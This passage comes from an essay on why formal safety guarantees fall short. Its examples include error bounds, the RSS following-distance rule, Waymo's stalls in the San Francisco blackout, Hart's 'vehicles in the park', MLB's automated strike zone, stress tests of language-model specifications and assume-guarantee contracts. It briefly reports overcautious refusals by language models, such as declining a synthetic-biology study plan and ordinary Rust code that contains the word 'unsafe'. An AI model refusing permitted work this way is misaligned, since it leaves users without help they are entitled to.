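With ε = 0.001, this is about 0.905 after 100 steps and 0.368 after 1,000. If a car makes ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes. To keep the bound at 0.99 for an hour of driving, ε would have to be below about 3 in 10 million. (The formula gives a lower bound. A car may well drive safely while its model is wrong about something.)

The formula also requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step *given that no error has happened before it*, because the bound comes from multiplying the chances of getting through each step. This is stricter than "wrong with probability at most ε per step" might suggest. Suppose a model is certain to fail exactly once in 1,000 steps and is equally likely to fail at any of them. Viewed from the start, each step has a 0.001 chance of failure, but the chance of getting through all 1,000 steps is zero, not the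 0.368 that the formula gives for ε = 0.001.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose running a system for a limited time and then verifying it again before it continues. Each proof is easier because n is small, but the combined probability over ten runs of 100 steps is still 0.368 unless people learn enough between runs to improve the model and lower ε.

All this assumes that ε is known. It could be estimated by counting how often the model has been wrong. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, show how much experience this takes. They prove that if an event has a small probability p on each trial, it has at least a 13.5% chance of never occurring in 1/p trials. They were writing about accidents, but the same arithmetic applies to model errors. They estimate that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to support a claim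 of one fatality in a billion hours, and would have to start again whenever someone changed its planning software.

Counting also faces an objection that Dalrymple and colleagues raise against testing. They say test results support a guarantee only if future conditions resemble the test conditions, and that designers should assume conditions will shift. An ε estimated from last year's driving likewise depends on future conditions resembling last year's. The guarantee therefore relies, through ε, on the assumption that the proof was supposed to avoid.

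Designers could also calculate ε by spreading probability over many candidate models and updating on evidence. This works well for disagreements among the candidates, but if none of them contains a moon, moonrise gets a probability of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues also want world models to handle "Knightian" uncertainty, to which nobody can attach a probability, and their formal definition lets a model return a set of probability distributions. This is a real improvement on a single number, but each distribution still covers only states of the world that somebody has described. The designers can add a state called "something else", but then they have to guess how likely it is and what it does.

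### Allowing for everything

A very broad model would have covered moonrise without the designers at Thule having to think of it, but it would also have made the radar useless. In such a model, any pattern of radar echoes might occur without any missiles, whether from the moon, meteors, flocks of birds or something else nobody thought of. A system could then be proved never to give a false alarm only if it never gave an alarm at all.

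Driving has the same problem, and engineers there have worked out a detailed response. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors, who worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, begin by giving up the obvious requirement that every action be absolutely safe, meaning that no accident can follow it. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has no absolutely safe actions, because the cars around it could all swerve into it. A rule against ever being in that position would amount to "staying in the parking lot".

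They replace "the car is never in an accident" with "the car never causes one". Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises the legal duty to take reasonable care. The simplest case has two cars in one lane, both driving forwards. The rear car must keep far enough back to stop in time if the front car suddenly brakes. The minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

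where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. During a response time ρ the rear car has not yet reacted, and may even be accelerating at up to a_accel. It then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at b_max at most. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

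Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values to regulators, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Let both cars travel at 25 metres a second (56 miles an hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a_accel = 2, b_min = 5 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. Then

$$d_{\min} = 12.5 + 0.25 + 67.6 - 39.1 \approx 41.3 \text{ metres}$$

The proof that this distance is enough works by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car responds as the rule requires, and the formula ensures that it does not hit the front car before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The same argument applies from that moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves a version of the rule as a theorem about cars whose motion follows differential equations, and another about cars approaching each other head-on in one lane.

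When the automated car is at the rear, ρ, a_accel and b_min describe the car itself, although b_min also depends on the road and could fail on standing water, like the aircraft's wheel sensor. Only b_max is an assumption about the other driver's behaviour. (When somebody else is following the automated car, ρ, a_accel and b_min become assumptions about that driver too.) If the front car has better brakes than expected and slows at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe distance rises to 49.1 metres. A rear car that was 41.3 metres behind, and performed no better than its assumed limits, would hit the front car at about 20 miles an hour without having broken the rule.

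If engineers choose a larger b_max, the proof covers more of the drivers on the road, but the car leaves longer gaps. If b_max is infinite, the last term disappears, so the car treats every vehicle ahead as though it were standing still. In the example, the gap grows to about 80 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say does not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the parameters, because the parameters determine what drivers are allowed to assume about one another.

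This is a sensible way to handle the trade-off, and it makes clear who decides, but it works only for variables that somebody has already put into the formula. An engineer can make b_max more cautious because the formula includes it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, found that the scenario in its worked example needs another restriction, "no comet", which corresponds to none of the model's explicit principles. Comets are unlikely to worry anyone, but people were still finding assumptions in the model's simplest rule, which covers two cars in a single lane, five years after the model appeared.

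### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars already had a rule for dark traffic lights, which was to treat them as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some of the cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

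In a filing with California's regulator, Waymo reported that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority lists at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative told the state regulator there had been a "small number of instances" of cars obstructing emergency vehicles.

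The company's own account suggests that the assumption that failed was roughly that a worker will answer soon after a car asks. This is true as long as the cars ask at different times. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of 800 cars needs help for one minute in every hundred, independently of the others. On average eight cars will need help at any moment, and there will hardly ever be more than twenty, so a staff of twenty seems ample. But if the power fails across a third of the city, hundreds of cars will need help at once for the same reason. The company's model of its own help desk can therefore be badly wrong even if every car's model of a dark junction is accurate.

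Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) raised a related problem in a published comment. Some of the taxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

The stoppages show a problem that a proof of the RSS distance rule would have missed. A stationary car cannot run into the car in front, so a stalled taxi satisfies the rule even with an ambulance behind it. The stoppages do not refute any proof, since RSS belongs to a different company and Waymo's explanation concerns operations and staffing. When Waymo added the confirmation checks, stopping to ask must have looked like the cautious choice, as it was for one car at one junction.

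Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This is a reasonable fix, similar to adding tractors to the model of traffic, but it doesn't identify what else could make hundreds of cars request help at once.

### Dickson's critique and the replies to it

Andrew Dickson has argued that formal verification will not provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. His central objection, which Smith also made, is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and no proof can establish that the symbols accurately describe a physical machine. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check that internal flaws would not cause the Perseverance Mars rover's onboard software to fail. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission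 fails, so even a perfect proof about the software would have left the other 80% unaddressed. Automated cars also lack proofs that they will not crash, although companies have spent heavily on them.

Dickson argues that the threats people worry about most are harder to model than cars. To predict precisely whether a new virus will harm people, he says, a model would have to simulate a human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, over years. In 2022, researchers at the leading edge simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. Even with a good model, someone would have to measure the body's initial state, and scientists have so far mapped about a millionth of one brain in comparable detail. He expects AI to help find proofs well before it helps build such models. He also asks how someone who receives a proof about a machine could know that it describes the machine in front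 of them.

One reader objected that Dickson attacks broader claims than the framework makes. On this view, his arguments work fairly well against the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who called provable safety the only path to controllable AI, but he treats Dalrymple and colleagues as if they had said the same thing. For example, building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens does not require simulating a body, because the machine could compare each order with a list.

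The objection is about half right. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does propose synthesisers that cannot make "certain pathogens", and it counts a bound on the probability of harm as a guarantee, whereas Dickson mostly attacks the idea of certainty. But the paper also gives a much more ambitious example, in which an AI system would verify that the risk of harmful applications of *any* given sequence stays below a set bound. Another is a system whose geoengineering plans verifiably stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. Dickson's argument about modelling applies fully to these examples. It does not apply to a synthesiser with a list of forbidden sequences, because everything the proof must cover is on the list. That proof does not cover a dangerous sequence that nobody has discovered yet.

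Dalrymple and colleagues replied to the general form of Dickson's argument before he made it. Like other defenders of formal methods, they point out that every strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. If nobody can build a world model good enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

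This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that testing avoids assumptions. Regulators can dispute a stated value of b_max more easily than an assumption buried in a trained network. But as with the flooded runway, nobody can write down an assumption that never occurred to them. This limits some of the alternatives less than others. Real use exposes a system to events that nobody has listed, while a proof covers only the events in its model. The Thule radar encountered the moon, and Waymo's cars encountered the power cut, without anyone having to imagine them first.

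Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans very reliably, and such an AI would need an accurate picture of the world. But a planner needs accuracy only along the route it intends to take, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every route to harm. The planner can also choose a route that tolerates surprises and correct its course as it goes. The AI's picture of the world might also be in a form that no human expert could audit, which would put it at Level 1 of the framework's own scale.

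Learning from real use means that somebody has to suffer the first failure. Smith accepted this for most software, which people come to trust after it has worked for a while, but he pointed out that nobody could responsibly test a nuclear missile defence that way. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise want guarantees most for the systems whose failures would be worst, and there will be the least experience with those systems from which to estimate ε.

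## Rules whose meaning depends on human practice

The designers at Thule were missing a fact, and once they knew about the moon, nobody had to debate whether it was a missile. Some specifications run into trouble even when everyone knows all the facts, because it is unclear whether words in the requirement R, such as "vehicle", "harm" or "reasonable", apply to them. People use these words competently every day, but nobody has written down a complete rule for using them, and there may not be one.

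### No vehicles in the park

In the best-known example, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park (*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, 1958). The rule plainly forbids cars, but Hart asks whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He says a general word has a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of debatable ones, which share some features with the core cases and lack others.

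Writing the rule in logic is easy:

$$\forall x\,(\text{vehicle}(x) \land \text{inPark}(x) \rightarrow \text{violation}(x))$$

A prover can use this formula once someone has specified which things are vehicles. Hart points out that logic can show what follows from a given interpretation of a word, but a person has to choose the interpretation.

An engineer would naturally respond by defining "vehicle". Hart considers a judge who defines it by three features of the standard case: it normally travels on land, can carry a person, and can propel itself. This definition covers an electric toy car and leaves out bicycles. It would also ban powered wheelchairs but allow a delivery robot of any size into the park, since the robot carries nobody. The engineer could fix each mistake, but only by asking what the rule is for, which differs from rule to rule. Hart also mentions a law against taking a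 stolen vehicle across state lines. An aeroplane might reasonably count as a vehicle under that law but not under the park's rule.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart with a case from the core. Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck in the park as a war memorial, on a pedestal. A truck is a vehicle on any sensible definition, yet it's hard to believe the rule was meant for this one. Fuller used the case to insist that a rule's language can never determine a legal outcome by itself. One example doesn't prove so general a claim, but it should still worry anyone writing a specification, because a detector that recognised vehicles perfectly would still report the memorial.

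### Vagueness, open texture and disagreement

Several different problems can make a word hard to define, and they need different remedies.

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, as "tall" and "heap" do. The remedy is to set a precise cutoff. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, suggest that we could agree to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. This cutoff is arbitrary, but a machine can check it. The minimum safe distance in RSS is a cutoff of this kind for "reasonable care".

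Open texture is harder to deal with than vagueness. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in 1945. On Shapiro and Roberts's reading, a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagines seeing a cat in the next room that later grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. We might call it a very unusual cat or a new species, and nothing in our past use of "cat" determines which. Shapiro and Roberts quote his contrast between the two problems: "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." We can sharpen "tall" because we know where its doubtful cases are, but we don't know in advance what the doubtful cases of "cat" will be.

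Their more practical example, taken from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, is the word "mother". Suppose a birth registry's software requires every child to have exactly one mother, and somebody has proved the database can never break this rule. This works for years, until a woman gives birth to a child who grew from another woman's egg. The clerk may know everything about the birth and still not know which woman to record as the mother.

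Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often appears when an assumption behind the use of a word turns out to be false. Here, people assumed that the woman who produces the egg also carries the child. So the word "mother" contained a domain assumption that nobody had thought to write into D. Once the case has turned up, people can easily decide it one way or the other, let the word have two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". But they can't do this for cases they have not imagined, and the new terms may have open texture too.

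Waismann's claim is most doubtful for scientific terms. He asks what we would say about a substance that passed every test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers would now answer that "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of ordinary gold, and that scientists can find out whether the new substance does. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject this view. If it's right, a specification about gold is safer than one about vehicles, which have no underlying nature. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes a different criticism, that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. This matters less to an engineer, because the registry's programmers could not have specified the answer to the question of the two mothers, whether it had no answer or only an unknown one.

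People can also agree about the facts and the meaning of the words and still want different rules. Cyclists and the parents of toddlers may want different things from the park, and a precise definition of "vehicle" would only show which group had prevailed. They need a decision process that the losing side will accept.

"Harm" is hard to specify for three reasons. The word is vague, so there is no clear point at which a bruise is bad enough to count. New cases also arise. Fifty years ago, nobody using the word had to consider whether a program that imitates a dead man's voice harms him. Finally, people who agree that a joke offended somebody may disagree about whether offence is a harm, because they disagree about how far to protect people from it. A specifier who mistakes this dispute for vagueness will pick a threshold that many users object to.

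### Seven years to automate the strike zone

Professional sport should be one of the easiest human practices to specify. Luqi and Goguen (1997), in *Formal Methods*, name sporting events as a narrow, orderly domain where formalisation tends to succeed, because sports have rule books, referees and governing bodies. They expect a regatta to be easier to formalise than a children's game, and politics to be harder than either.

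*Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) studies a single baseball rule, the one that defines the strike zone. A pitcher throws the ball past a batter, who tries to hit it. If the batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a "strike" if any part of the ball passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above a slab called home plate, and a "ball" otherwise. The rulebook defines this box by the batter's body. In 2019 Major League Baseball (MLB) began testing the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS), which makes the call with tracking technology, and it took seven years to settle how the system should work.

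Wang and colleagues followed the project from December 2024 to December 2025. They interviewed seven MLB executives who worked on ABS and eleven fans, attended four spring training games and a minor league game, and watched the All-Star Game online. One of them attended two umpire training camps. They also read five books on the rules, about 40 press articles and documents that MLB supplied. They did not interview players or working umpires, so their account of why MLB made its choices comes largely from MLB.

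The zone that ABS enforces differs from the rulebook's in every respect they compared:

| | Rulebook zone | ABS zone |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the uniform trousers, in the batting stance | 53.5% of the batter's standing height |
| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, in the batting stance | 27% of the batter's standing height |
| Shape | Three-dimensional box | Flat rectangle |
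| Position | Over home plate | At the midpoint of home plate |

For a batter six feet tall, the ABS zone runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. If he crouches, the rulebook zone shrinks and the ABS zone stays the same.

Measurement explains only part of the difference. MLB tried a zone based on the batter's stance in 2023, but dropped it because of concerns about unreliable data. Among other difficulties, the system had no measurement point between the hip joint and the shoulder. Height was easier to use than stance.

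MLB still had to choose the percentages, and it considered what makes a good game. Fans wanted more action, so MLB looked for a zone that would lead batters to hit more balls into play. This was difficult because a smaller zone reduced strikeouts but let more batters walk to first base. Over the years MLB tried tops from 51% to 56% of the batter's height, a range of 3.6 inches for the six-foot batter. League officials have put the tracking system's median error at 0.17 inches, so the choice of definition could move the top of the zone by about twenty times the typical measuring error.

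MLB made the zone flat because umpires didn't call some curveballs the way the rulebook requires. A curveball drops sharply as it crosses the plate, so it can clip the rulebook's three-dimensional zone and still look like a bad pitch. Under the rulebook it is a strike, but umpires usually call it a ball. In 2019 ABS used the three-dimensional zone, and players complained about the curveballs. MLB asked umpires which pitches they would never call strikes. An executive recalled their warning that if they called such a pitch a strike, "the dugouts are going to go crazy and nobody's going to believe ...". MLB replaced the three-dimensional zone with a flat rectangle and then moved the rectangle back from the front of the plate, so that ABS would call fewer of these pitches strikes.

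The rulebook makes the umpire's judgement final as well as defining the strike zone, so it doesn't settle whether umpires had been getting curveballs wrong and the machine should have corrected them. Baseball introduced balls and strikes in 1864 to stop teams from wasting time with pitches nobody could hit and swings meant to miss, and the zone is meant to mark out pitches that a batter can hit. The text, this purpose and the umpires' habits mostly lead to the same call, but they conflicted on curveballs, and MLB had to choose between them.

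MLB also had to decide when to use ABS. It tested full automation, in which ABS makes every call, and a challenge format, in which umpires make the calls and a team can appeal to ABS until two of its challenges have failed. MLB chose the challenge format for the 2026 regular season. In the top minor league in 2024, teams made an average of 3.9 challenges a game, covering roughly 1% of pitches.

In a 2024 survey by MLB, 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% preferred human umpires alone, and 8% preferred full automation. Among fans the figures were 47%, 30% and 23%. Wang and colleagues took these figures from MLB's documents and give no sample sizes. Most people in both groups wanted some form of the technology (62% of players and coaches, 70% of fans), but most did not want it to make every call. One reason is that full automation would end "framing", in which a catcher moves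 subtly while catching the ball so that a borderline pitch looks like a strike. Baseball people regard this as an art rather than cheating.

Wang and colleagues conclude that an enforcement technology is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. This describes well what players face in a challenge, where the ABS call is final. But it is incomplete, because MLB rejected several versions of ABS as unsatisfactory. If each version had simply been the rule, MLB would have had no grounds for rejecting it.

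The final ABS zone is about as formal as a specification can be, so the study doesn't show that the strike zone is impossible to specify. But MLB reached that specification by changing the rule, and it had minor leagues to experiment in and the authority to impose the result. Most people who want to automate a rule have neither, and the 52 programmers in the speed-limit experiment had only two weeks.

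### Two general accounts

Andrew Selbst and colleagues had already described this kind of difficulty in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), which concerns attempts to make machine learning fair. Computer scientists manage complexity by abstraction, treating a component as a set of inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Selbst and colleagues list five "traps" that await them when people are part of what they ignore:

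- The framing trap is to leave out part of the system in which fairness has to hold, for example by modelling a risk score and not the judge who reads it.
- The portability trap is to move a tool to a social setting that it does not suit, like the password-protected door that worked in an office and failed in a care home.
- The formalism trap is to let a mathematical definition stand in for a social concept whose meaning depends on context and procedure and is open to dispute.
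- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.
- The solutionism trap is to assume that the best answer to a problem must involve technology.

The first two traps come from getting D wrong, and a more careful engineer might avoid them. The formalism trap concerns R, so more careful modelling will not prevent it. For example, MLB could have tracked curveballs to a thousandth of an inch without learning whether they should count as strikes.

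*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) distinguishes normative uncertainty, where a standard exists but the machine hasn't learned it, from normative indeterminacy, where people have no standard or consensus for it to learn. MLB had both problems. Umpires already had a convention about curveballs, so MLB could discover it by asking them. But there was no convention for how many strikeouts the game should have, so MLB had to choose the top of the zone.

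Dobbe and colleagues use "vagueness" broadly to mean any lack of clarity in our relationship with the world, and they connect three philosophical theories of vagueness with three approaches to AI. The usual example of vagueness is a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time.

According to one theory of vagueness, if grains are removed from a heap of sand one at a time, it stops being a heap at an exact number of grains, although nobody knows the number. Dobbe and colleagues link this theory to preference learning, in which a machine treats human preferences as unknown and infers them from behaviour. They object that some behaviour is hard to observe, and that observing it may require surveillance.

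Another theory is that no description can capture everything about the world, so even complete knowledge would not give us the number. Dobbe and colleagues connect this theory with people who think human values are too varied for any single scheme and so refuse certain systems altogether, such as facial recognition. They say it is still an open question how refusal alone would lead to anything more just.

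Under the remaining theory, a heap is whatever a community agrees to call a heap. Dobbe and colleagues see the many mathematical definitions of fairness as an example of this, and criticize the theory for leaving designers or users to decide which community's definition applies.

Their own proposal borrows the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which the options matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they aren't equal either. They argue that formalism alone can't resolve such choices, and that developers need deliberation with the people affected, including those who dissent. They want this when developers decide what a system is for, what it will represent, what it will optimise and how it will fit into use. For instance, a feature that developers leave out of the model may be one that users would have wanted to argue about. (Readers of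 the paper should know that it glosses verification as asking whether "the right system" was built, which is Boehm's description of validation.)

Most defenders of formal methods would agree that formalism alone is insufficient, since they already leave validation to people. The disagreement is about what those people are doing. If they are reporting preferences they already have, better surveys and learning algorithms should reduce the need to involve them. But if they form a view only by arguing about the case, there is nothing to learn until they have argued. The baseball study suggests that a single rule can raise both kinds of question. Dobbe and colleagues do not test their proposal on a system. If the argument ends without agreement, they say only that developers should keep open the option of not designing the system.

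### Conflicts and silences in rules for language models

AI companies now publish long documents, often called model specifications or constitutions, that describe how their language models should behave. The documents are in English, so they are not formal specifications, but they do a similar job. Companies train models to follow them, and anyone can ask whether a model's answer complies.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for situations these documents don't settle. They started with a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They sampled 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that brought the values in each pair into conflict. One request was for an exciting story about two 14-year-old shoplifters, with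 no moral lesson. They also made versions in which the user leans towards one value. This produced over 410,000 scenarios, from which they took a varied subset of about 300,000.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value, took the larger of the two as their measure of disagreement, and counted 1.5 or more as high. For example, the standard deviation is 1.5 if six models score 6 and six score 3. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

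These counts do not measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues built the scenarios to cause conflict. Disagreement between companies also does not reveal a fault in any one document, since the companies may want different things. A better test uses the five OpenAI models, which share one published specification. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with it. All five OpenAI models failed in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1% of the scenarios where they disagreed strongly with one another. The rate was 9.7% in the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7% in those with the least.

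When five very different answers all fail, there may be no answer that would pass. Zhang and colleagues found requests that could be dangerous but could also be legitimate research. Helping may break the safety rules, while refusing breaks the rule to "assume best intentions". In other cases the document gave no guidance. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm. Only some then suggested other ways to stay safe, but the judges passed them all.

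The judges also disagreed with one another. When a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged that the answer complied because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged it noncompliant because leaving out established science is itself inaccurate. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.42.

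Some of these failures may come from models breaking clear rules. Judges can misread a clear rule too, although Zhang and colleagues checked the judges' disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations. They also count an answer as a failure if the judges call it "ambiguous". The models and the specification date from 2025, and OpenAI has since revised the specification. The relation between disagreement and failure is therefore more informative than any one percentage.

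Before a solver could check the rules for contradictions, a person would have to translate "assume best intentions" into a formula, which means deciding how much benefit of the doubt to give someone who might be a researcher. Defenders of formal methods could fairly say that the solver would then have found contradictions between the formulas without needing 300,000 scenarios.

### Specifying less than the whole concept

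The best reply is that a specification needs to capture only as much of the meaning of "harm" or "vehicle" as the job requires, and engineers have several ways to do this.

Designers can train a machine on human judgements and put the learned concept in the specification. Nobody has to define "vehicle" if a classifier can recognise one. This helps where a practice exists that nobody has written down. A system trained on umpires' calls would probably have learned to call curveballs as umpires do, without MLB spending years on the problem. It would also have learned to repeat umpires' mistakes when catchers frame pitches, and it could not have learned how many strikeouts fans want. A verifier could prove that a robot never takes an action that a classifier labels harmful, but this would not prove that the classifier labels actions correctly. Zhang's three judge models had all learned English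 from enormous amounts of text and were given the whole specification, but they still interpreted it differently. Newer models may agree more often, but models trained on similar text could also agree on an answer that many people would dispute.

Engineers can also use several definitions at once. The park's gate might admit anything that no acceptable definition counts as a vehicle, such as a football, and stop anything that they all count as one, such as a car. It would call an attendant about the rest, such as bicycles. This handles vagueness well, and it can handle disagreement if each side contributes a definition. It helps less with Fuller's memorial, because every definition counts the truck as a vehicle, so the gate stops it without calling the attendant. It also fails when a system has to satisfy all the definitions and they conflict. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that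 definitions of fairness can be incompatible in criminal justice.

The remaining option is a cautious proxy, a simpler condition that is stricter than the real one. A synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list does not need the concept of harm. This works best when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. That is not the case in baseball, where a wrongly called strike hurts the batter about as much as a wrongly called ball hurts the pitcher. Even when one mistake is much worse, a cautious proxy can block harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology, which they attribute to a filter meant to prevent biological weapons. Other models refused to write ordinary code in the programming language Rust, apparently because the request contained the word "unsafe", a standard term in the language.

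A proxy can still be useful if people describe accurately what it guarantees. Suppose the park puts posts 1.5 metres apart across its only entrance. It can then promise that nothing wider than 1.5 metres will drive in. That promise is easier to check than "no vehicles", but it allows motorcycles. A turnstile would stop motorcycles, but also prams and wheelchairs. Either barrier would block an ambulance until someone unlocked it.

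## Systems that interact with others and change their surroundings

Suppose a park has a locked barrier that someone must come and open for ambulances, and the park promises that no ambulance will wait there for more than five minutes. Unlocking the barrier takes a minute, and a security firm has promised to get a guard there within four minutes of a call. The park can keep its promise as long as the guard arrives on time.

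### Proofs that depend on the neighbours

Engineers use the same arrangement to verify systems too large to examine whole. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove that each component behaves correctly if its neighbours behave in a stated way, then check that the neighbours do. Ten components with 1,000 states each can have up to 10³⁰ joint states, but checking the components one at a time means examining only about 10,000 states.

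*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) uses the notation ⟨A⟩M⟨P⟩ for the claim that component M has property P whenever its environment satisfies assumption A. The simplest rule covers two components:

$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\, M_1\, \langle P\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_2\, \langle A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle P\rangle}$$

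In the park, M₁ is the barrier, M₂ is the security firm, P is the five-minute limit, and A is the guard's arrival within four minutes. The claim on the upper left is that the barrier meets the limit if the guard arrives on time. The claim on the upper right is that the firm always gets a guard there on time. If both are true, the barrier and the firm together meet the limit. (From the barrier's side, A is a domain assumption, part of the D in D, S ⊢ R.)

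The claim about the firm can fail without any change to the barrier. The park might switch to a cheaper firm that promises a ten-minute response. The firm, which the park does not own and cannot inspect, might cut its night staff. If the barrier also calls the guards for every delivery van, they will learn that most calls aren't urgent and start responding more slowly. In that case the barrier has made A false by its own behaviour, while working as specified.

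Under the usual definition, given in *Pacti* (2023), a contract is a pair (A, G) of assumptions and guarantees. A component fulfils the contract if it satisfies G in every environment that satisfies A. The contract requires nothing of it in other environments. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) explains that a system can fulfil (A, G) exactly when it can make the implication A → G true, and this implication is true whenever A is false. So if the guard takes four and a half minutes, the barrier can stay shut all day without breaking its contract.

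A strong assumption can also make a guarantee almost worthless. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) includes a toy version of a protocol by which several databases either all record a transaction or all abandon it. The paper shows that one component guarantees consistency, assuming that no database ever abandons a transaction. The proof is easy because databases that never abandon a transaction cannot disagree about abandoning one. The paper states that the assumption is only for demonstration, but a customer told only that the component was verified would not know about it.

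Neighbours often depend on each other, which causes a subtler problem. Imagine two driverless cars that reach a four-way stop together. Each maker guarantees that its car will cross if the other car crosses. Let G mean that the first car crosses and G′ that the second does, so that each car's assumption is the other's guarantee (A = G′ and A′ = G). By the definition of composition in *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), the two cars together guarantee

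$$(G \lor \neg A) \land (G' \lor \neg A')$$

This is true whether both cars cross or neither ever moves. The two-component rule above avoids this problem by not allowing circular arguments. More elaborate rules allow circular arguments for guarantees never to do something, but require each component to keep its guarantee one step longer than its neighbours have kept theirs. Those rules do not generally cover guarantees to do something eventually, such as to cross a junction.

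Verifiers can handle the replacement of a neighbour well if they can examine the new one. For any component with finitely many states, an algorithm can construct the weakest assumption, which is satisfied by exactly those environments in which the component has the property P. The park could include this assumption in its next call for bids.

However, knowing what a component requires of a neighbouring system does not ensure that the system will meet those requirements. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out that nobody can prove that assumptions about an environment hold until the environment is fixed, so a component can pass verification and still fail in use. They propose checking the assumptions while the system runs. If a neighbouring system belongs to someone else or keeps learning, the environment may never be fixed.

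### The flash crash of 2010

In financial markets, automated systems interact with many others that belong to someone else. The official account of the best-known failure involving such systems is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and securities. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* and analyse the trading records.

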